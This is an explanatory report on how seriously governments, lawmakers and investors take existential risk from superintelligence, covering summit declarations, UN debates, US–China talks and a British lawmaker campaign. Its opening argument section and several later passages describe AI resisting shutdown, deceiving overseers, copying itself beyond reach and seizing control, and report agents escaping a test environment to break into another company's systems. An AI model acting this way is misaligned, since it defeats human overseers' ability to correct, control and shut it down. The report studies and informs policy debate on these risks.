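# How seriously investors and policymakers take existential risk from superintelligence

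## What it means to recognise existential risk from superintelligence

Existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems far more capable than people will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Philosophers and a few computer scientists have discussed the idea for decades, and since 2023 the discussion has spread to legislatures and financial markets. In September 2026, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* called it a "gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of other people.

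It is not easy to tell how far policymakers (legislators, ministers and officials) and investors (from venture capitalists to pension fund managers) accept the claim. People use the key words loosely, and they often have reasons to say more or less than they believe.

### The terms

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. One example would be a single system that outdid the best virologists, programmers, lawyers and military planners at their own work. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Definitions in campaigns and bills differ. *Statement on Superintelligence*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for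 a prohibition*, says "most". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a much lower threshold in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Models already on sale in 2026 arguably match people across a broad range of tasks. President Trump uses the word as another name for AI, as *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, published by Common Dreams, noted with some scorn, so a politician who talks about superintelligence may not mean machines that outthink people.

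An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The wording goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* distinguished such dangers from disasters humanity could recover from, such as a conventional world war. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, cautioned that the notion is still not completely clear, and philosophers disagree about whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value. Because the definition covers more than extinction, a minister who fears that people will permanently lose their say over the future is talking about existential risk, whether or not she expects anyone to die.

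A catastrophic risk is smaller than an existential one. It involves very large harm that humanity would survive, such as a cyberattack that shuts a country's hospitals for a week. California's Senate Bill 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), addresses risks of this kind. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. These thresholds are far below extinction, so a legislator could vote for the bill while rejecting the idea that AI could cause human extinction.

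Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a model might copy itself to rented servers in several countries and keep running after its developer had switched off the original. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), similarly describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The term is also used much more broadly. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a policy practitioner calls it "poorly defined to date", and even a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically qualifies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports finding no clear common definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. An irreversible loss of control does not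 have to end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also includes futures in which people survive but are permanently marginalised.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Anthropic, with its Mythos and Fable models, is an example from 2026. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

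In recursive self-improvement, an AI model would research, design and train a more capable successor with little human involvement, and that successor would then do the same. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, partly to prevent recursive self-improvement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

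### The argument for the risk, and why sceptics reject it

In outline the argument runs as follows.

1. Several leading companies say they want to build superintelligence, and they may succeed.
2. The last stretch could be quick. If AI takes over AI research, each generation speeds up the next and people have little time to check the results.
3. Developers cannot yet guarantee what such a system would aim at. They train models by rewarding behaviour, and a model can learn something other than what its trainers intended. In one experiment researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
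4. A capable system with the wrong aim has a reason to resist correction, because a shutdown would stop it from reaching that aim. It might deceive its overseers or copy itself out of their reach.
5. If the system outperforms people at nearly everything, they may never win control back. What happens to humanity then depends on what the system does.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at OpenAI, joined the company's board in September 2026. He wrote at the time that without more robust alignment, he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, in which case "most people could die". AI could also lead to disaster while under human control. A terrorist group could use a very capable system to design a pathogen, or AI that locates a rival's nuclear forces could undermine deterrence and lead to war.

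Some insiders have estimated the risk from AI, but their estimates cover different outcomes. Axios reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Axios also pointed out that a figure of 10 per cent from someone at an AI laboratory can simply be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

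Some sceptics think that AI systems will never become capable enough to pose an existential risk, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The doubt about capability has become harder to defend because frontier models improved so much during 2026 at working alone, hacking and speeding up AI research. Those gains do not show that a system would act against its overseers, or that it would succeed if it did.

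Another objection compares AI to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Omaar (2023), an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, told a US Senate forum that halting physics research over that possibility would have been misguided. She also cited a finding that scenarios for AI disaster remain largely informal, so it is unclear which of them experts find most plausible. This second objection seems stronger. The collider comparison is weak because CERN, the laboratory that runs the machine, has tried to calm the fear, whereas several people who run AI companies say their own product could be lethal.

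Some people also discount the warnings because they distrust those giving them. When a senior Anthropic researcher said in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, some observers took it for "fear marketing" a few weeks before the company's share sale. Pentagon officials dismissed that month's warnings as a recurring panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount someone's testimony, but it has no bearing on whether developers can control what they build.

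### Five steps of recognition

"Taking the risk seriously" can mean anything from mentioning it in a speech to casting a vote that ends one's career. The five-step scale below is this report's own, not an established one. The senator and the fund manager are invented.

| Step | The senator | The fund manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mentions the risk | Quotes a scientist's extinction warning in a hearing about chatbots and children | Adds a sentence on "existential concerns" to a letter to clients |
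| 2. Accepts it as possible | Tells a reporter that it could happen and that she does not know how to weigh it | Tells colleagues the idea is not absurd, and leaves it out of his forecasts |
| 3. Judges it likely or near | Says she expects superintelligence within ten years and puts the chance of disaster at one in five | Thinks disaster is a real prospect before his younger clients retire |
| 4. Ranks it above competing aims | Says she would accept slower growth, or a smaller lead over China, to reduce it | Says he would give up returns sooner than fund a company that skips safety tests |
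| 5. Acts at a cost | Votes for limits on AI training that her largest donors oppose, and loses their money | Sells a profitable AI holding and falls behind his competitors |

People do not have to climb the steps in order. Omaar was a sceptic, yet she told senators that they should contend with the possibility and proposed an institute to watch for signs of human-level AI, which puts her at about step 2. People can also rank the risk above other aims without judging it likely, much as a homeowner insures against a fire she does not expect. Bostrom argued in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk is worth an enormous amount. Critics object that this reasoning lets a tiny probability that nobody can check outweigh everything else.

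Inaction by an investor is weaker evidence of disbelief in the risk than inaction by a legislator. A senator's vote can change the law, but if a fund manager sells his shares in an AI company, somebody else buys them and the company carries on as before. He could be terrified and still see no point in selling.

### Why belief is hard to observe

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements a speaker can make without giving anything up. The invented senator can reach step 4 with such statements in a single interview, and so can a colleague who does not believe them.

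Both groups have motives to overstate the risk. Alarming language gets a politician attention, and a company can use it to advertise how powerful its product is. Lawyers who draft a share-sale document such as Anthropic's S-1 have a reason to list every conceivable hazard, because a warning makes it harder for investors to sue later. They also have motives to understate it. An official may fear ridicule, or may not want to frighten off a company that plans to build data centres in the district. A fund manager with a large position in AI shares gains nothing by telling clients that the companies might end the world.

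Worry about AI in general is also often mistaken for worry about extinction. Sanders kept the two apart in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026. NDTV Profit's *'AI Is A National Emergency'* reports that he listed lost jobs, privacy, children's mental health and the stability of democracy before turning to an "even greater" concern, the future of the human race. He also cited figures showing that 70 per cent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and 81 per cent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI, but neither figure measures belief in extinction. A person can oppose a data centre because of the electricity bill, and Axios noted that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before the extinction debate reached them. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) described a growing number of lawmakers calling for new rules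 after the warnings of September 2026, but they too could have been responding to any of these worries.

One way to tell whether people mean what they say is to look for costly signals, which are actions that would demand too much of someone who did not hold the belief. A commuter who says a bridge is unsafe probably means it if they drive an extra hour every day to avoid it.

Anthropic gave a real example on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its stock market debut. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei, who wrote of "costly delays", said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The company appears to be making a real sacrifice. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported Amodei's point that only a few months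 often separate the leading American companies, and that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects.

Anthropic's delay is still an ambiguous signal. A company that sells itself as the careful one may win customers and goodwill by waiting, and Amodei used the same essay to call for laws that would also bind his competitors. Some of the work goes into protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, which a company would want to do whether or not it feared extinction. How much a company gives up is a better guide to how much it cares than to what it fears. Second-hand accounts can also exaggerate what a company has done. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) describes Anthropic as "halting development" of its most advanced models, although Amodei had announced a delay and called stopping or pausing AI development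 "both infeasible and undesirable".

No single kind of evidence covers all five steps. Official statements and counts of lawmakers show who will mention the risk or accept it in public. Anonymous surveys get closer to private belief if the question is about extinction rather than AI in general. Securities filings show which dangers a company thinks it has to disclose. Investors' purchases and insurance contracts can show which beliefs people will back with money. Asset prices combine many traders' views, but Bostrom pointed out that betting on human extinction would be foolish because nobody could collect. Investment flows can help show whether money drew politicians' attention to the risk. The events of 2026 show who changed position and what preceded the change, while experiments can test whether a particular message caused it. Laws and budgets show what governments will give up to address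 the risk.

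## What governments have said since 2023

Governments began to talk publicly about extinction from AI in the spring of 2023, shortly after the people building it did. They later backed away from the subject and then returned to it. Even when a statement commits a government to little, its exact wording can show whether the government accepts the possibility or only alludes to it.

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

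On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award (computing's best-known prize), and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A week later the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported that hundreds of scientists and public figures had signed.

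Calling something a global priority comes close to step 4 on the scale. But the signatories did not have to say how likely they thought extinction was. Signing also did not oblige them to give anything up, and Altman and Hassabis went on building more capable models.

The British government responded within days. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that reports of existential risk from AI would worry people and that his government was looking at the matter very carefully. He went further in a speech on 26 October 2023, quoting the extinction statement and saying that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this and that some experts thought it would never happen. This position is step 2, because Sunak accepted the risk as possible but declined to call it likely. The speech stands out because it addressed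 existential risk directly, while most leaders since have preferred a milder term.

Britain also used its presidency of the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 to hold the Council's first meeting on AI. China's representative said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The Chinese metaphor suggests loss of control, but it is too vague to show whether the speaker meant unruly chatbots or human extinction. The American warning was about people misusing AI against other people.

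Sunak's main diplomatic achievement in this area was *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to it at a summit in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. They affirmed that the most capable models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system does something its makers did not want.

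The declaration does not use the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". The governments said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI worsening risks such as disinformation. They called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of possible remedies. They promised to act "as appropriate" and asked one another to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. This puts the declaration at step 2 for catastrophic risk, but it reaches step 1 for existential risk only if the phrase about control counts as a mention.

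### What a signature can show

Sunak had quoted the extinction statement only six days before the summit, so the host had considered extinction even though the declaration doesn't use the word. Officials negotiating a text of this kind usually remove anything that one of them refuses to accept, so a missing phrase is poor evidence of what most signatories thought. The phrases that remain are better evidence, because even the most reluctant government accepted them. It is therefore significant that China, the United States, India and Saudi Arabia all signed a text containing "catastrophic harm" and "issues of control" as early as 2023.

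Still, a government can accept a phrase without believing it. Vague wording makes agreement easier because one minister can take "catastrophic" to mean an engineered pandemic and another a week-long power cut, and both can sign. The UK government (2023) announced the declaration as a "world-first agreement" that established a shared understanding of the risks. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some who welcomed it thought it needed to be more specific. Governments also sign to please the host or to be invited to the next meeting, and the invitation may matter most to a country worried about falling behind in AI.

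A speech by one minister is better evidence of what one government thinks than a declaration is, because no other government had to approve the wording. But as with a declaration, the next government can freely drop the position, as the United States did a little over a year after Bletchley.

### The retreat of early 2025

Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Its definition of those models mentioned the ability to evade human control through deception, so the revocation removed an official American text that came close to naming loss of control as a risk.

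In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused.

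The United States and Britain probably had different reasons for refusing to sign. Vance objected to heavy regulation and to international rules that would bind American companies. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. A government very worried about dangerous AI could have made the same complaint. Neither Britain's refusal nor China's signature is good evidence of how seriously that government takes the risk.

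Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It had set up the institute in 2023 to test frontier models. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name a few months later. The word had come to cover everything from offensive chatbots to human extinction, which may be part of why politicians in both countries wanted to stop using it.

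Governments retreated on existential risk, but mainly in what they were willing to say. The new US administration also changed priorities, saying openly that it put speed and dominance first. There is little evidence that the British government changed its beliefs.

### The subject returns

The next prominent text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, came from outside government. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The institute listed human extinction among the concerns behind the statement. The signatories included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Calling for a prohibition is step 4, since it puts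 the risk ahead of the benefits of building the technology. These signatures show that the idea had become respectable among former senior officials, but all three had left office and did not have to defend the policy against Treasury forecasts or Chinese competition.

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 did little to bring extinction risk back from the edge of the agenda. The Indian hosts focused on development and wider access to the technology, which are reasonable priorities for India. The name of the summit had also changed, from the AI Safety Summit at the first meeting to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India.

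The Security Council discussed AI repeatedly in these years, mostly in connection with subjects other than existential risk. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a second formal meeting, which the United States convened in December 2024, and informal ones on disinformation and on trustworthy AI. At a debate in September 2025, according to the United Nations record, an expert briefer described loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use and the concentration of power. He was a guest of the Council, so his remarks are not evidence that governments accepted this view.

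On 23 September 2026, France convened a UN Security Council meeting on AI. Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026), citing Security Council Report, described it as the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio told the ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent". He asked for cooperation against catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

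The company chiefs were nearly as blunt. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to The Siasat Daily's *Tech leaders to UN*. Governments then had to answer these claims in public, so the Security Council meeting is a better test than most of how seriously they take the risk. *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) contains the British reply. Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) summarises the speeches of all five permanent members, and The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes the Chinese and American ones.

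| Government | Position on 23 September 2026 | Source | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The company heads "are right" that they cannot prevent disaster alone | Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | 2 |
| France | AI capabilities must not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks | 尚 and 谭 | 4, in words |
| China | The world should "attach equal importance to development and security" | The Business Times | 1 |
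| Russia | Reducing the risks begins with human control over AI, and each state should decide on the controls | 尚 and 谭 | 1 |
| United States | Worries about control are "not a reason to pause its further development" | The Siasat Daily | 1 |

France went furthest. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot proposed a rule that, taken literally, would mean slowing down whenever capabilities got ahead of safety. He also compared AI today to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Only nineteen months earlier, his own government had hosted the summit at which safety lost priority. France also gives up fairly little by taking this position, because most of the companies it would slow down are American or Chinese.

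The British speech is harder to place. Step 2 seems right, though a sceptic could argue for step 1. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband endorsed the warnings without reservation ("We must act on their warnings"), in the same session where Amodei spoke of a risk to humanity as a whole. On a generous reading, this is the clearest acceptance of existential risk by a British minister since Sunak. But Miliband spoke only of "disaster", and the risks he said Britain would take up as chair of the G20 in 2027 were jobs, children, cybersecurity, biosecurity, national security and financial stability, not loss of control. He also said that there was no choice to make between progress and safety, which lets a government avoid ranking them.

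Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that countries should share good practice instead of building a global regulatory scheme. Trump had likewise rejected any "globalist scheme" the day before. Kratsios did not deny that AI might escape control, and a government could accept Bengio's whole warning and still think the United Nations is the wrong body to deal with it. The American position is therefore better evidence of how high a priority Washington gives the risk than of whether it believes in it.

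### The European Union

The European Union has said more in its legal texts than in its diplomacy. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023, but the more durable wording is in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, adopted in 2024. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law) repeats almost word for word the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent. It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. Within a year, a vague phrase that diplomats agreed in England became part of the background to binding law, which is a reason not to dismiss declarations altogether.

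The Commission's July 2025 code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it agree to assess their most capable models for four kinds of risk: loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. Lawmakers do not usually ask companies to test for something they think impossible, so the EU is at least at step 2. Neither text gives a probability or a date, or makes extinction the reason for the rules, which also cover matters such as discrimination and product safety.

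### China

Chinese officials have talked about keeping AI under human control more consistently than American ones. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 included that aim. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document that a national standards committee on cybersecurity issued in September 2024, is the most explicit official Chinese text on the subject. It says that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. This is much closer to the argument for existential risk than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and it puts the committee at step 2. The committee has less authority than the Politburo, but it probably would not have published such a passage against the leadership's wishes.

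Xi Jinping has used gentler language. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He said much the same to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

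There are reasons for caution about China's stated concern with losing control of AI. For a government that censors its own internet, "human control" may partly mean control by the state, in which case an AI system that says forbidden things would count as a failure of control. Concern about safety also supports other Chinese aims. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used the dialogue with Washington to argue for a central role for the United Nations in governing AI. At the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and promoted open-source models, which are China's strength. Releasing powerful models openly is also an odd policy for a government that ranks loss of control above other dangers, because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded.

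### The US–China dialogue

In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must stay in charge of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more cooperation followed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments would start talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The shift was largely due to Mythos, a model Anthropic held back from public release because hackers could exploit it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", a concern about misuse by people that two rivals can easily share.

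Bessent also said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in the technology, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to start from American practices and values and spread them to the world. A government that ranked the risk first would want to talk whichever country was ahead, and arguably more urgently if it was behind. His admission puts American policy below step 4.

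The United States and China held a first conversation about AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

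The agreement covers less than its name suggests, since Trump often uses the term for AI in general. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name, but the Chinese foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Because the two governments could not quite agree on what to call the subject, the name is not evidence of whether either expects machines to become more intelligent than people.

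The incident channel is potentially more substantial. Bessent said future talks could cover how to respond to uncontrollable autonomous AI agents, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He thereby accepted that governments might have to deal with loss of control, which is step 2, though an uncontrollable agent could do a great deal of damage without coming close to ending humanity. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the White House announcement, noted that the announcement gave no date for the channel to open and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The same summit's arrangement to lower tariffs was more specific, covering $30 billion of goods in each direction.

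Bessent returned to the subject in a speech in November. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, quoted him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release "and for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". If they did exchange testing practices, it would be a modest concession between rivals, since each would learn something about how the other examines its models.

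Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The leaders released no written statement that included this, and the public account comes from Bessent's remarks to CNBC, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The understanding goes beyond the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. It would help prevent a war started by an AI system misinterpreting radar data, but it would do little against a system that people could no longer switch off, because such a system would act without human approval.

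Trump's remarks at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week give a fair idea of the American position at the end of 2026. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and said "we have to watch it". Read literally, this is step 1. It shows more concern than Vance's speech in Paris, which treated safety as a distraction, but less than Sunak expressed in 2023.

### Central banks

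Central bankers have mostly treated AI as a question of productivity and financial stability. The Bank of England, for example, has studied what could happen if many trading firms relied on similar models and sold at the same time, or if banks depended on a few AI suppliers. Finance ministries have also focused on risks that are serious but would not threaten humanity's survival. By May 2026, the US Treasury was working with the country's 11 largest banks to patch weaknesses that models like Mythos could exploit, according to The Daily Signal.

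One exception came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, where two economists published a chart in June 2025 showing possible paths for American income per person. On one path, AI adds a little to growth for a decade. On another, machines surpass human intelligence and end scarcity, and income rises steeply. On a third, the machines turn hostile, humanity dies out and income per person falls to zero. The economists noted that scientists in the field take the possibility of extinction seriously, but they saw little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either extreme.

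The chart attracted attention because people don't expect to see human extinction charted on a central bank's website. It appeared in a short article by staff economists, which did not set out Federal Reserve policy. By including the third line, the economists accepted extinction as a possibility worth drawing, which is step 2, but they left it out of their expectations, much as the invented fund manager does. A central bank would have little reason to go further even if its governors were privately alarmed. Its main tools are interest rates and bank supervision, and neither could stop a superintelligent system from escaping control.

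## How many lawmakers say the risk is real

A government's official statements don't show how many of its legislators agree with them. A few people have tried to count the lawmakers who acknowledge the risk, though most of those counting want the number to be high. In Britain, about 125 lawmakers had signed a campaign statement by mid-2026, roughly 7 per cent of the members of the country's legislatures. In the US Congress, between half a dozen and two dozen of the 535 members acknowledge the risk, depending on how strictly one reads their words.

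Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He was reportedly still the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed such a statement when the British campaign began in late 2024.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

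ControlAI is a non-profit that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez delivered most of the British briefings and described the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). It works roughly like this:

1. Staff write to lawmakers they have never met, including those with no known interest in AI, and keep writing to those who do not answer.
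2. Lawmakers who agree to meet get a briefing of about 45 minutes. It opens with the 2023 extinction statement and the names under it, because a lawmaker has more reason to listen to Geoffrey Hinton than to an unknown adviser. The staff then explain how developers train AI models, and why models sometimes deceive people although nobody programmed them to.
3. The staff ask the lawmaker to support a short written statement in public.
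4. They also ask which colleagues might be interested, and for an introduction if they need one.

By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers briefed by ControlAI had signed. The rate later rose to about one in two, according to lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The writer belongs to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. ControlAI (2026) reports that it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all countries by March 2026, plus more than 90 US congressional offices. According to lgonza, the campaign had briefed 18 members of Congress in person, and the rest of those meetings were with staff.

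All these figures come from the campaign or people close to it. The signatures are easier to check than the briefings because ControlAI publishes the names, and a politician listed by mistake could complain.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is more carefully worded than the campaign's description of it. Lawmakers who sign it affirm that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which is true whether or not those people are right. The signatories also claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the British government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. They do not themselves say that AI could cause extinction. Yet when Lord Goldsmith became the 90th supporter, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was "acknowledging the extinction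 threat posed by AI".

That reading is generous but defensible. A politician who found the idea ridiculous would be unlikely to put her name and photograph under a sentence about extinction. When ControlAI first showed the text to MPs and parliamentary staff, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". A typical signatory seems to be at about step 2 on the scale, accepting the risk as possible. The statement gives no probability or date, and signatories do not have to rank the benefits of AI against protection from its risks, because the statement says Britain can have both.

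### The trend and the share

| Date | UK signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 25 (a third of the 70 or more briefed) | García Martínez |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 | ControlAI |
| January 2026 | More than 110 | ControlAI |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Ahmed |

The last figure comes from *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in Fortune. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026), an update on the campaign, reports that growth became non-linear once the coalition reached 40 or 50 members, and that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The signature counts only partly support this. The coalition gained about 65 names in the six months to November 2025 and 35 in the following six. By then, though, some supporters were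 doing more than signing. MPs called for a prohibition on superintelligence in debates and newspaper articles in December, and the House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January. Recruitment may well have slowed because the campaign had started asking existing supporters to do more.

The 125 lawmakers include 32 members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and 93 from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. lgonza's figure of 8.9 per cent "of all parliamentarians" appears to be wrong. It implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the two Westminster houses alone, so the devolved politicians are counted in the 125 but not in the total.

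Here is the calculation with both parts matched. The split between the three devolved legislatures comes from the names on ControlAI's list, and the seat numbers predate the May 2026 elections.

| Legislature | Signatories | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons and House of Lords | 93 | About 1,400 | 6.6% |
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12.4% |
| Welsh Senedd | 9 | 60 | 15.0% |
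| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 7.8% |
| All | 125 | About 1,680 | 7.4% |

The share of lawmakers who signed is highest in Wales and Scotland, whose legislatures have no power over national security. This may be chance, since the numbers are small, or politicians may find it easier to sign when someone else makes the decision.

### Who signs, and what it costs them

ControlAI says it approached every lawmaker in the UK. It had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026, so at most about one in ten agreed to a briefing. Those who did were probably more curious or more worried about AI than their colleagues, and García Martínez began by seeking out people interested in the subject. The 50 per cent who sign after a briefing is therefore almost certainly too high an estimate of the share of Parliament that would sign if briefed, and the 7 per cent is too low.

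If half of the 160 briefings led to a signature, about 45 of the 125 supporters must have signed without one, for example by email. They may already have been convinced, or may have found the statement easy to agree to.

Signing was probably easy for most of them. Labour had promised binding regulation, so a Labour MP who signed was asking her own government to keep its promise. ControlAI's polling with YouGov also found that 87 per cent of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, so signing would probably offend few voters. Peers do not face voters at all. García Martínez acknowledges that the first ten or so supporters took more of a risk, because they had no colleagues to point to. Later supporters could see that people they trusted had signed and come to no harm, so their signatures are weaker evidence of private conviction.

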